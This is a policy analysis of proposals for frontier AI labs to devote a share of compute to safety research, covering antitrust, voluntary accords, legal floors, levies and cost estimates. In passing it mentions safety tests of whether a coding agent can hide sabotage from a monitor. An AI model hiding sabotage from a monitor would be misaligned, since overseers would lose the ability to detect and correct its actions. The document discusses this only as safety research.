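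Officials have been skeptical of an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, gave his personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for one while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). In October the Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Some smaller developers agree. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the AI company Cohere, called the big labs' plans "a cartel by another name", Yildirim reported.

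Congress has considered a narrower exemption. In July a bipartisan pair from each chamber introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. It would let AI companies share information about security threats and coordinate their responses, and the attorney general could ask a court to stop any company that abused the exemption, according to the office of Rep. George Whitesides, a sponsor. Senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill at one stage of the negotiations, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt the companies.

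Antitrust specialists seem to prefer guidance to an exemption. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), in which a group of experts answered how the law should treat an agreement between AI companies to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. The most common answer was that Congress should not create an exemption but that government guidance would help. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for rules that restrict competition. Another, citing the engineers' case, objected to letting officials weigh safety against lost competition at all. The Chamber kept the answers anonymous and did not say how many people replied, so they are better evidence of the range of expert opinion than of how common each view is.

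In December 2024, the Department of Justice and the FTC withdrew their general guidance on cooperation between competitors, which dated from 2000. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against the withdrawal, as Felstead notes. The agencies are now working on a replacement, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

Labs that did not want to wait could ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, in which the department gives its view of a specific plan. They would have to describe the facility in detail, including who could join, what information the members would exchange and who would control the chips. The department would probably approve a plan more readily if it covered only research and not the pace of development.

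## The case for a legal minimum

Antitrust law limits what labs can agree among themselves. If five competitors agreed to move a quarter of their chips to safety research, their customers might sue them for cutting output. Congress could instead require every lab to make that move, and the labs would not need an agreement.

Supporters of a legal minimum think voluntary contributions will be too small, because a lab pays the full cost of what it gives while most of the benefit goes to others. In the earlier example of free riding, a lab gained 6 by dropping out. A fine of more than 6 would make dropping out worse than contributing, so labs would have a reason to contribute even if they did not trust one another.

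Labs could instead promise to match one another, but then the least willing lab tends to set the amount. Suppose four labs would each give 5 percent of their compute if all the others did, but the fifth will give only 1 percent. The four can settle for 1 percent, or go ahead without the fifth, which then gets the findings without contributing and keeps more chips for capability research. A law that set the minimum at 5 percent would bind the fifth lab too. Since every lab would give up the same proportion, a lab with 20 percent more chips than its nearest competitor would still have 20 percent more after both contributed.

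Even labs that cooperated perfectly might do too little safety research. If a project costs $10 million and is worth $8 million to all the labs together, they will turn it down, even if it is worth $50 million to the public.

### What the labs have already promised

The labs' most prominent joint promise does not require them to reserve a set share of compute for safety. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), it describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. First, the company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and tries to stop them from hacking other systems. Second, an internal team checks that these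 controls work. Third, an independent auditor or evaluator checks them again. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

A lab could do all of this whether it used 1 percent or 30 percent of its compute for safety research. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which might one day include a share of compute for that research.

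The Accord creates no new legal requirements. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called it "morally binding", and that the companies already take some of the measures or had already promised them. They also quote Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, who thinks that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the risks. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the text allows for the steps to be turned into law later, and that Amodei described the Accord as only "a start".

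In December each of the six companies agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026, and to set minimum internal standards within a month after that. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. If Congress later set a legal minimum, auditors with enough access to check a lab's safety controls might also be able to check how it uses its chips.

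### Two floors on compute

The AI Futures Project published its proposal in August 2026, after most of a week of brainstorming, and calls its ideas tentative. The proposal sets two floors, or minimum shares.

The first floor would require a frontier company to use perhaps 70 percent of its compute to run models for outside customers. The company could keep earning money but would have far fewer chips for developing stronger models. It might try to get around the rule by paying an outside firm to generate training data with its models and send the data back, or by training on its customers' conversations. AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies agree not to do either.

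The second minimum is the share mentioned earlier, perhaps 25 percent, for published safety research or donations of compute to safety nonprofits. A company that met both minimums exactly would have 5 percent left for capability research.

Auditors would work inside the company with access similar to a privileged employee's. They would check that compute reported as serving customers was really used for that, and they would see the full records of the safety work. AI Futures Project thinks that if the penalties were harsh enough, interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might be sufficient to verify the shares of compute.

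The safety floor would start at about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm even if labs spent all of it on capability research. The government would adjust the publication rules until the work produced safety progress without too much capability progress, and only then raise the floor towards 25 percent. AI Futures Project recommends trials of 5 to 20 percent as preparation. It is confident that the full restrictions should apply once AI can fully automate coding, but its members disagree about whether to impose them sooner.

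The full floors would be a drastic change. The table compares them with two other splits, and all three are illustrations, not measurements.

| Percent of compute | Customers | Safety research | Capability research | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's reference case | 45 | 5 | 50 | None |
| AI Futures Project's two floors | 70 | 25 | 5 | None |
| Dean and Larsen's example of a slowdown | 51 | 11, including other research with little effect on capability | 19 | 18, for misuse screening and idle chips |

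The change might be even larger for a real lab. Gan cites the 2026 accounts of one frontier lab, in which serving paying customers took up at most 27 percent of compute spending. If spending is a fair guide to chip use, that lab would have to raise the share of its chips serving customers to 70 percent.

### Publishing instead of classifying

AI Futures Project's August proposal would have auditors check whether a company has published its work, which is easier than deciding whether each experiment was safety or capability research. Most research would mix the two, and a company knows much more than its regulator about what an experiment is for.

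By default, the company would publish the results of everything it ran on its safety compute. It would also publish the code, with exceptions approved in advance, such as code that reveals how a model is built. Researchers could ask the auditors to let them withhold more in particular cases, but the auditors would have instructions to ensure that any capability progress was published.

Suppose a lab labels a project "reliable training" and runs it on 5,000 of its safety chips for 30 days, which costs $9 million at $2.50 per chip-hour. The real aim is to make training cheaper, and the project finds a method that can save each of five similar labs $20 million. If the lab had done the work in its private capability share, it would have kept the method secret and gained $11 million while its competitors gained nothing. Because it used the safety share, it has to publish the method. It still gains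 $11 million, but each competitor saves $20 million without paying for the research, so the lab ends up $9 million worse off relative to each of them.

This may not always deter the lab. It has still made money, and it had to use those chips for published work anyway. With only 5 percent of its compute left for private capability research, it might rather make a discovery it has to share than make none, especially if the method works best on its own models. The rules would also need a short deadline for publication, since a lab that could wait a year might have the method to itself for most of the method's useful life.

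AI Futures Project expects some capability gains even with publication. In its forecasts, it assumes that the 25 percent safety share speeds up capability research as much as an extra 5 percent of compute would, which equals the entire share left for capability research.

The main acknowledged weakness of a legal minimum is that labs may keep their best models and code out of published work. Suppose a lab wants to know whether its newest coding agent can hide sabotage from a monitor. A proper test would use the code and methods behind that agent, but publishing them would help competitors copy it. So the lab tests an older, simpler agent and publishes everything. This meets the legal minimum, but the result might not apply to the agent customers use.

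More exceptions would make the research more relevant but harder to police. If auditors let a lab withhold part of a project, they have to judge whether that part contains capability progress, and publication was meant to make that kind of judgment unnecessary.

AI Futures Project considers another version roughly as good as its own. Labs would keep their safety research private, while auditors checked that it was safety research and estimated how much the lab would gain by using any capability insights in its frontier models. The government would adjust the legal minimum based on the size of those gains. Labs could use their best models, but the auditors' job would be much harder and other developers would not get the findings.

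Donating compute avoids the leaks, because the lab hands over chips without revealing its code. A shared safety facility could qualify as a recipient if it were a nonprofit. If five labs with 100,000 chips each met the whole 25 percent requirement this way, they would supply 125,000 chips, compared with 5,000 for the voluntary pool that starts at 1 percent. But the law would also have to give the facility access to the labs' models, or it could study only public ones.

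### A third of the research budget

In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least one-third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, which would leave up to two dollars for other research for every dollar spent on those areas. AI Futures Project's two floors would allow much less capability research. Of the 30 percentage points left for research, 25 would go to safety, leaving only one unit of compute for capability research for every five used for safety.

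Because a budget includes salaries as well as chips, a lab could move towards one-third by hiring safety researchers without giving them much more compute. "Ethical use" also covers more than research on preventing serious harm. And if lawmakers turned the call into a rule, a lab could record some training runs as product development to shrink the budget to which the one-third applied. A minimum share of all compute would be harder to avoid in this way because moving chips between departments would not change the total.

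### A levy that pays for a public facility

A government could also tax compute and spend the money on safety research. AI Futures Project lists taxes and subsidies among the ways to influence how companies use compute, but doesn't develop the idea. Gan notes that Jones ends a 2025 paper on spending to reduce AI risk by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that most AI models run on, should fund safety research.

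A levy of 5 percent of the rental value of every chip-hour would come to 12.5 cents at a rental price of $2.50. Five labs that each ran 100,000 chips all year would together pay about $550 million, enough to rent 25,000 chips for a public facility for the year. If lawmakers instead fixed the levy at 12.5 cents and the rental price doubled, the revenue would cover only half as many chips.

The levy would be easier to enforce than a floor on safety research. Inspectors would only have to count chips and the hours they ran, because a lab would owe the same amount whatever it used them for. The public facility would choose the research, so labs could not pass off capability research as their contribution or steer the work away from awkward questions about their own products.

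But the facility would have to rent chips in a tight market, and it would not automatically get to study unreleased models. A lab might also cut its own safety team and say that it already pays for safety through the levy. A floor is stronger on model access and staffing because the work can stay with the people and models inside the lab. A law could combine a small floor for research inside each lab with a levy for independent work, and require labs to run approved outside experiments on their own machines.

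### Research under the wrong label

The publication rule reduces the need to classify research, but later proposals have returned to classification. Under Dean and Larsen's November plan, companies would use AI and human reviewers to sort their work into capability and non-capability research, and an outside auditor would check the result. They say misclassified capability work is one of the forms of cheating that worry them most.

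One of their safeguards is to publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from the non-capability category, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. If a tenth of that compute were really going to capability research, the sample would have about a 96 percent chance of including at least one such project. If only 2 percent were, the chance would fall to 45 percent. Readers would still have to recognise from the description that the project was capability research.

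Dean and Larsen think that their basic method would not withstand strong pressure to cheat, but that additional checks could limit the error to about 6 percent. If this means 6 percent of all compute, the error could be larger than a 5 percent trial floor and about a quarter of a 25 percent floor.

A strict definition of safety research would reduce cheating, but it would also hurt honest labs. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI progress. That caution makes sense for a limit on capability research, but under a minimum for safety research it would exclude some genuine safety work. A lab could then do the work lawmakers wanted and still break the law.

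Neither publication nor classification guarantees that the research is good. A lab could use up its quota on huge, dull experiments that need little staff time. Public results would at least let outsiders notice this, and donating the chips would let someone else choose better experiments.

### Competitors abroad

A US law would not bind Chinese developers. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China in capability by about four to eight months, but that China would need roughly a year to catch up if US development stopped. It says much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using American algorithms, so a slowdown in the US would slow China too. The US could lift the restrictions if China came close to overtaking it.

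Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the more important US advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China. This is a good defense of a safety floor alone, because reserving 25 percent of all US AI compute for safety research would still leave almost seven times China's total for other work.

It is a weaker defence of the two floors together. They would leave 5 percent of US compute for capability research, which China could match by using just under half of its chips. The US could move chips from serving customers back to research, but only if the government noticed the danger and changed the rules in time.

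Publication could also give foreign developers any capability advances that came out of the safety work. Partly for this reason, the AI Futures Project would apply the publication rule only to safety research within the US, and would consider publishing all AI research only as part of an international agreement.

### When regulators get it wrong

Nobody knows whether 25 percent is the right figure. Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "pacing", deliberately controlling the speed of AI development, has no agreed meaning and that many proposed mechanisms are flawed. But he expects governments to try it, and thinks they will choose a bad version unless someone works out a better one first.

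*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes first specifying which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and setting thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff towards serving customers, safety research or making society more resilient. The paper also recommends avoiding rules that put cautious companies at a disadvantage or that officials could easily misuse. This approach would cost less if the dangers never appeared, but the government would have to recognise that a threshold had been crossed before much harm was done.

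A fixed share is somewhat protected against misuse because it applies equally to every frontier company. AI Futures Project argues that officials could more easily use subjective risk assessments to punish a company they disliked. Westover (2026) has a related worry in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. He expects industry pressure to turn auditors' approval into a formality if they must decide whether a company has made a convincing case that its model is safe.

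Theory also offers some support for setting a share before anyone knows how well safety research works. In a simulation of Gan's model, committing early to constant shares does almost as well as choosing them after learning more, provided that safety research does not also advance capability. If it does, the gap can be larger. This exception matters because AI Futures Project expects most research to advance both safety and capability.

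California lawmakers are considering a bill that would let a regulator set a minimum amount of compute for safety. State senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on December 7, 2026, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). From April 2027 the bill would cap the share of compute that the largest developers could use for frontier AI research and development. From July 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services could also set the safety minimum.

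In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill but find several weaknesses. They have advised one of its sponsoring organisations. Developers could measure their computing power by whichever method gave the most flattering figures. They might also avoid the cap by doing research with models just below the bill's size threshold. Independent checks of their compute reports would not begin until October 2028. If the regulator set a safety minimum as soon as it could, labs would report their own compliance for 15 months before anyone outside had to verify it.

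Mowshowitz writes that a year earlier he would not have endorsed such a bill, because he feared officials would implement it badly or too aggressively. He now endorses it because he thinks AI could begin improving itself within a year, which makes waiting for a better law the greater risk. The case for a 5 percent trial depends less on that forecast, since a mistake at 5 percent would do little harm and regulators would learn whether their auditors could do the job.

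## What a contribution would cost a lab

Five percent of a frontier lab's compute now costs around a billion dollars a year or more, whether the lab gives it voluntarily or because a law requires it. The opportunity cost, in lost sales or a delay to its next model, does not appear in the lab's accounts but may matter more to it than the money.

### What the labs spend

In October 2026, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic filed a registration statement that reports $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expense and $16.286 billion of revenue in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The expense is growing so fast that any annual figure soon goes out of date. Gan notes that it was $5.56 billion in the second quarter, four times as much as a year earlier.

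OpenAI spends more, with a commitment of about $50 billion for compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry. Google DeepMind's spending is harder to work out because the parent company's chips also serve cloud customers and other AI products. Epoch AI therefore estimates how many chips each lab uses and converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing capacity.

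| Lab | H100-equivalents in use, end of 2025 | 90% range | 1 percent of the estimate | Rental value of that 1 percent, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 17,430 | $382 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 15,830 | $347 million |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 11,900 | $261 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 9,960 | $218 million |
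| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 6,150 | $135 million |

The last column assumes a price of $2.50 per chip-hour, which is probably too high for such large buyers. Anthropic's actual expense in the first half of 2026 works out to about $1.70 per chip-hour if its fleet stayed at its December size, and less if the fleet grew.

These labs have 6 to 17 times as many chips as the 100,000-chip labs in the earlier examples. If each of the five contributed one percent of its chips, a shared facility would have about 61,000 H100-equivalents instead of 5,000.

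A lab's total compute is much larger than its research compute, which is much larger than the compute for any single model. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at most 27 percent of its compute budget on serving paying customers. The rest, at least $6.5 billion, went to research, model development, internal use and free users. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025.

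Epoch AI estimates that final training runs, which produce the models a lab releases, took less than half of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. It also found that they took a minority of research compute at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers. A contribution can therefore be very large compared with one final training run but modest compared with the rest of the lab's research compute.

### How much compute safety already gets

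In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute from July 13 to 20, 2026. AI-driven research and development used about 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

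The 6 percent figure is based on what Gan describes as best-effort labels for a single week. Anthropic says in its registration statement that it plans and assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", so it does not routinely keep the accounts that an auditor would need. Westover and Sheffield think the boundary around capability work is too fuzzy for any classification to be exact. Two labs could do the same research and honestly report quite different safety shares.

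A lab could count the compute it uses to monitor agents as safety research or as part of the cost of running them, and this choice could greatly change how much it appears to spend on safety. Anthropic, for example, screens its agents' actions before they take effect, and it analysed more than a billion of their decisions from August 2026.

A figure from a single week may also be atypical. Suppose a lab uses 100 units of compute for research, including 6 for safety. The next week it finishes a training run and moves 40 of the 100 units to serving customers. Safety's share of research compute rises from 6 to 10 percent, although the safety team still has 6 units.

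The percentage also doesn't measure all the effort a lab puts into safety. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic warned that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training.

Better figures may follow. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Anthropic plans to have its embedded evaluators monitor measures like these. For now, one lab's estimate for one week is a rough starting point, and other labs may not devote the same share.

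### A contribution in dollars

The table below uses Anthropic because it has disclosed the most. The calculation has four steps:

1. Doubling the first-half expense of $8.945 billion gives $17.9 billion a year. This is conservative, because the second-quarter rate would give $22.2 billion.
2. Multiplying by 0.1, 1 or 5 percent gives the cost of the contribution.
3. Dividing by $1 billion gives the share of a final training run. The $1 billion is an assumption. At $2.50 per chip-hour, 100,000 chips would cost $540 million for 90 days, and the assumption allows for a run nearly twice that size.
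4. Safety's 6 percent is a share of research compute, so it has to become a share of all compute. If research uses 73 percent of the total, safety uses 6 percent of 73 percent, or about 4.4 percent of everything. Dividing the contribution by 4.4 percent gives the last column.

| Share of total compute | Cost per year | Share of a $1 billion training run | Multiple of present safety compute |
|---|---|---|---|
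| 0.1 percent | $18 million | 2 percent | 0.02 |
| 1 percent | $179 million | 18 percent | 0.23 |
| 5 percent | $895 million | 89 percent | 1.1 |

The last column is sensitive to the 73 percent figure, which includes free users and internal use as well as research. If research used 60 percent of Anthropic's compute, safety would get 3.6 percent of the total, and a 5 percent contribution would be 1.4 times the compute it now uses for safety.

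For OpenAI, the same three contributions would cost $50 million, $500 million and $2.5 billion, based on its planned spending for 2026. Completing the other comparison would require knowing OpenAI's current safety share.

If Anthropic did not cut its own safety work in response, a 1 percent contribution would therefore add about a quarter to its safety compute, and a 5 percent contribution would more than double it. The 5 percent contribution would cost nearly as much as the assumed training run, but a lab could contribute that much without cancelling its next model by running fewer experiments, serving fewer customers or buying more chips.

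Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's funds at $131 billion, more than 700 times the cost of a 1 percent contribution. Chips are harder to find at short notice than cash. The company buys most of its compute through multi-year commitments that start well before it uses the machines. Lending 1 percent of those chips to a shared facility might not change its total compute expense, because it would already have promised to pay for them, but the opportunity cost could still be large.

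### What the customers would have paid

Anthropic had $16.286 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and used at most $2.4 billion of compute to serve paying customers. Each dollar of that compute brought in an average of at least about $6.70. If Anthropic contributed 1 percent of its total compute, took all of it from the compute serving those customers, and lost revenue in proportion, it would lose around $1.2 billion a year, nearly seven times what it pays for the contributed chips.

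The loss is probably smaller than the average implies. A lab that had to serve fewer people would first cut the work that pays least, or access for free users, who bring in no subscription revenue. It could also raise prices. Gan cites work by Demirer and colleagues, which found that a 1 percent rise in the price of language-model use reduces demand by just over 1 percent in the short run. At that rate, a small cut in supply raises prices by almost the same percentage, so total revenue hardly changes.

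For example, contributing 1 of the 27 percentage points of compute that serve Anthropic's paying customers would cut their service by 3.7 percent. If a 1 percent price rise reduces demand by 1.1 percent, the price would rise by about 3.5 percent, and the company would lose about $110 million a year instead of the $1.2 billion it would lose at an unchanged price. But the price rise would work only if other labs made similar cuts, since customers could otherwise switch to a competitor. An antitrust plaintiff would look for this kind of joint price rise.

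Giving money may therefore be much cheaper for a lab than giving chips. Lending chips that cost $179 million could lose a lab anything up to $1.2 billion in sales, whereas giving the same amount in cash would cost it only the $179 million. The facility could spend the money on machines that the frontier labs do not use. Epoch AI estimates that the five biggest labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

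A cash contribution, like a levy, would not provide access to unreleased models. Chips may also become harder to rent if the top labs take a much larger share of the world's compute, which Epoch AI thinks may happen within a few years.

### How many days of delay

If the chips come from capability research, customers lose nothing at first, but better AI models arrive later. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates the delay with a model of a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

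At full speed, with the 50 percent research share and six-month doubling of compute mentioned earlier, a lab gets through this period in 18 months. AI helps with the research, so by the end the same compute produces progress ten times as fast as at the start. Extra compute brings diminishing returns because the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of the compute used for research. Halving that compute therefore cuts the pace to 71 percent of its former level.

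The 18-month figure comes from a worked example by AI Futures Project, and Gan chose most of the other figures for illustration. The results follow from these assumptions and are not a forecast.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, derives the finishing date from the idea that a lab needs a fixed amount of accumulated research capacity to get from the start to the end. With a constant research share, the lab's research capacity doubles every 12 months, because capacity grows with the square root of compute. The total it has accumulated after T months is proportional to the square root of its research share x, multiplied by 2^(T/12) − 1. Setting this equal to the total that a full-speed lab accumulates in 18 months gives:

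2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

Here x is a percentage, and the last bracket equals about 1.83. If the lab halves its research share to 25 percent, √(50/25) is about 1.41, so the right-hand side is 3.59 and T is 22.1 months. Halving the share delays the lab by only 4.1 months. The delay would be 7.5 months if compute did not grow. Growth shortens it because the lab does more of its research later, when it has more chips.

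Moving one percentage point of compute out of capability research delays the finish by about 0.11 months, or a little over three days. The delay is the same whether the lab gives the chips away or moves them to its own safety team. The table lists this delay with the other two costs.

| Share of total compute | Accounting cost per year | Revenue lost per year, if it all comes from paying customers | Delay over 18 months, if it all comes from capability research |
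|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | $18 million | $120 million | 8 hours |
| 1 percent | $179 million | $1.2 billion | 3.4 days |
| 5 percent | $895 million | $6 billion | 18 days |

The revenue column uses Anthropic's average revenue per unit of compute and assumes that prices don't change. The last two columns are alternatives, because a chip that is serving customers is not doing research. The delays also assume that the lab gives up the same percentage throughout the 18 months. Since its compute doubles every six months, a 1 percent contribution would be eight times as much compute at the end as at the beginning.

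A takeoff period four times as long only about doubles the delay. One point causes a delay of 0.07 months if the period lasts 9 months, and 0.15 months if it lasts 36.

The result also depends on how strongly research responds to compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses Ryan Greenblatt's model, in which progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. If labour stays the same, halving compute slows progress to 73 percent of its previous pace, close to Gan's 71 percent. But if progress were fully proportional to compute, Gan's formula would give a delay of about 0.15 months per point.

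Tadepalli also thinks research compute has mattered more to recent progress than some estimates suggest. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that AI caused 80 percent of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that the true share is below half after accounting for the company's growing research compute. A lab that agrees would be more reluctant to give up research chips.

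Labs already accept some delay for safety. According to Gan, Anthropic said in its registration statement that it has delayed releases and limited the initial availability of models so that its safety measures could keep up. But it chose those delays for particular models. A fixed contribution would slow its research every week, even when it saw no special danger, and the harm from losing a few days would depend on what its competitors did.

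### Customers or capability research

Gan also asks whether it is better to take extra safety compute from customers or from capability research. Gan compares how much each option reduces the risk of catastrophe per unit of service that customers lose, and does not count the lab's profits.

Suppose a lab wants to give one more percentage point of its compute to safety. If it takes the point from customers, they get less service straight away, but better models still arrive on time. If it takes the point from capability research, customers keep their present service but wait longer for better models. They may also wait longer for extra chips, because in Gan's model the lab no longer needs chips for capability research once the takeoff period ends, and a delay pushes that date back.

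Whether customers or capability research would be the cheaper source of compute depends on how many of the released chips customers can use. Gan sets the threshold at 63.5 percent of all compute after the takeoff period. Customers are the cheaper source if they could use more than that, and capability research is cheaper if they could use less.

In one case, customers can use every released chip, and their share of compute rises from 45 to 95 percent. A delay then deprives them of a lot of service, so taking compute from customers reduces about a third more risk than taking it from capability research, for the same loss of service. In the other case, the released machines are unsuitable for serving customers, whose share stays at 45 percent. They lose much less service from a delay, and taking compute from capability research reduces more risk for the same loss, by a similar margin.

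The 63.5 percent threshold applies to a lab that has already raised its safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent by taking compute from its customers, a bigger change than most proposals for a shared facility would involve. For a contribution of about 2 percent, Gan's formula gives a threshold of about 54 percent, because customers who still have plenty of compute lose less by giving up a little more. The two cases, at 45 and 95 percent, still fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

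The threshold also rises with the share of compute that a lab uses for capability research, because a lab with a large research programme loses less time for each percentage point it gives up. If that share is above 64 percent, taking the compute from capability research hurts the lab less than taking it from customers, no matter how many chips customers could use later. Below 42 percent, taking it from customers always hurts the lab less.

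In the first half of 2026, at least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes from those accounts that extra safety compute should come from slowing capability research. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the 73 percent includes free users and internal work. If those took 10 percentage points, the research share would be 63 percent, just below the level at which the conclusion is certain. In 2025, Anthropic's share for uses other than paying customers was at least 62 percent, and OpenAI's research share was about half. For a lab in this range, whether safety compute should come from capability research still depends on what customers could do with the extra chips.

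The value of service to customers is also uncertain. Gan assumes that it grows with the square root of the compute they receive, and finds that faster diminishing returns would shift the answer strongly towards taking compute from capability research. The last few chips customers receive would then be worth little, but removing a substantial amount of compute would soon affect uses that they value highly. The price evidence from Demirer and colleagues also points towards capability research, although customers may respond differently over a longer period.

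A lab might well prefer to take its contribution from the compute that serves customers instead of from research. Anthropic's customers have historically wanted more compute than it had, and the company describes itself as "first and foremost a research lab". Gan infers that it values another unit of research compute more than the revenue that unit could earn from customers. Research compute, which Gan's test selects on Anthropic's accounts, is therefore the source the company would be least willing to cut. If an agreement required only 1 percent of total compute, Anthropic could take it all from customers and leave its research at full speed. Labs that wanted the pool to slow capability research would have to write that into the agreement.

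### Idle chips, old chips and busy hours

A lab can reduce the cost of a contribution by lending chips it has little use for. Anthropic warns in its registration statement that if its needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure poorly suited to them. Lending those machines would cost it very little, though their usefulness to the facility would depend on the experiment.

Suppose an old chip does a quarter as much work as a new one, and a lab lends the facility 10,000 old chips. That counts as 2,500 new chips in computing power. A team testing a monitor on hundreds of small models could probably use the old chips just as well as the new ones, since each model fits on a few chips. A team retraining a frontier model might find them too slow or short of memory, so the contribution could be almost useless to that team. Researchers should therefore be able to refuse machines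 they cannot use, and refused machines should not count towards the lab's quota.

The effect on customers also depends on the time of day. If serving customers takes 45 percent of a lab's chips at the busiest time and 30 percent for eight hours each night, then 15 percent of its chips are free during those eight hours. That equals 5 percent of the lab's chip-hours for the whole day, so the lab could meet a 5 percent commitment at night without turning customers away.

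A lab that runs all its compute as one pool can use these chips for training at night, so contributing them would reduce its research time rather than its revenue. Researchers at the facility would also have to save their work every morning and restart it in the evening, which is a nuisance for a long training run but hardly matters for a batch of ten-minute tests.

If a lab promised chips only when demand was low, researchers couldn't rely on them, because demand can surge with little warning when a popular model comes out. The contract could let a lab take its chips back at short notice, up to some limit, if it returned more chip-hours later. For example, a lab that withdrew 1,000 chips for a week might owe the facility 1,200 chips for a week within the following two months. The extra 200 would compensate researchers for the interruption and discourage the lab from withdrawing chips every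 time demand rose.

Customers would also lose more from a contribution as a takeoff period went on. In Gan's model, a lab has eight times as much compute after 18 months, and each unit of compute provides ten times as much service because the models are better. Since the value customers get grows with the square root of the service, they lose almost nine times as much at the end as at the start when the lab gives up the same percentage of its compute. For a given average percentage over the period, customers would lose less if the labs contributed a larger share early and a smaller share later.

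### Why equal percentages are not equal burdens

Asking every lab for the same percentage of its compute seems fair, but the labs would first have to agree on which chips to count for each lab. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) distinguishes the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent most of it from cloud companies, so they would owe almost nothing if the agreement counted only chips that a lab owned. SpaceX rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, so under the same rule it might have to contribute for chips that its competitors were using.

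Counting the chips each lab uses avoids this, but is hard to do for a lab inside a larger company. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, so a 1 percent contribution could be anywhere from 10,000 to 25,000. Google could also move an experiment to another division, so the agreement would need to cover AI research anywhere in the parent company.

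Even when the count is accurate, giving up the same percentage of compute delays some labs more than others. By Gan's formula, assuming an 18-month takeoff period, a lab that uses 73 percent of its compute for capability research loses about 0.08 months for each percentage point it gives up. A lab that uses 35 percent loses 0.16 months, because each point is a larger part of its research programme.

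Smaller labs may also have less compute to spare. Suppose that a competitive final training run uses 200,000 H100-equivalents at any lab. On Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI would have about 1.54 million left for everything else, and SpaceXAI would have 415,000. If each lab contributed 5 percent of its total compute, OpenAI would give up 5.6 percent of what it had left and SpaceXAI 7.4 percent.

The labs could allow for this by exempting the first 300,000 H100-equivalents that each of them uses. To raise the same total as a flat 1 percent, they would have to contribute about 1.3 percent of everything above the exemption. OpenAI would then contribute 1.1 percent of its total and SpaceXAI 0.7 percent. A start-up would contribute nothing, but OpenAI would have to accept smaller competitors keeping a larger share of their chips.

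## How much safety extra compute would buy

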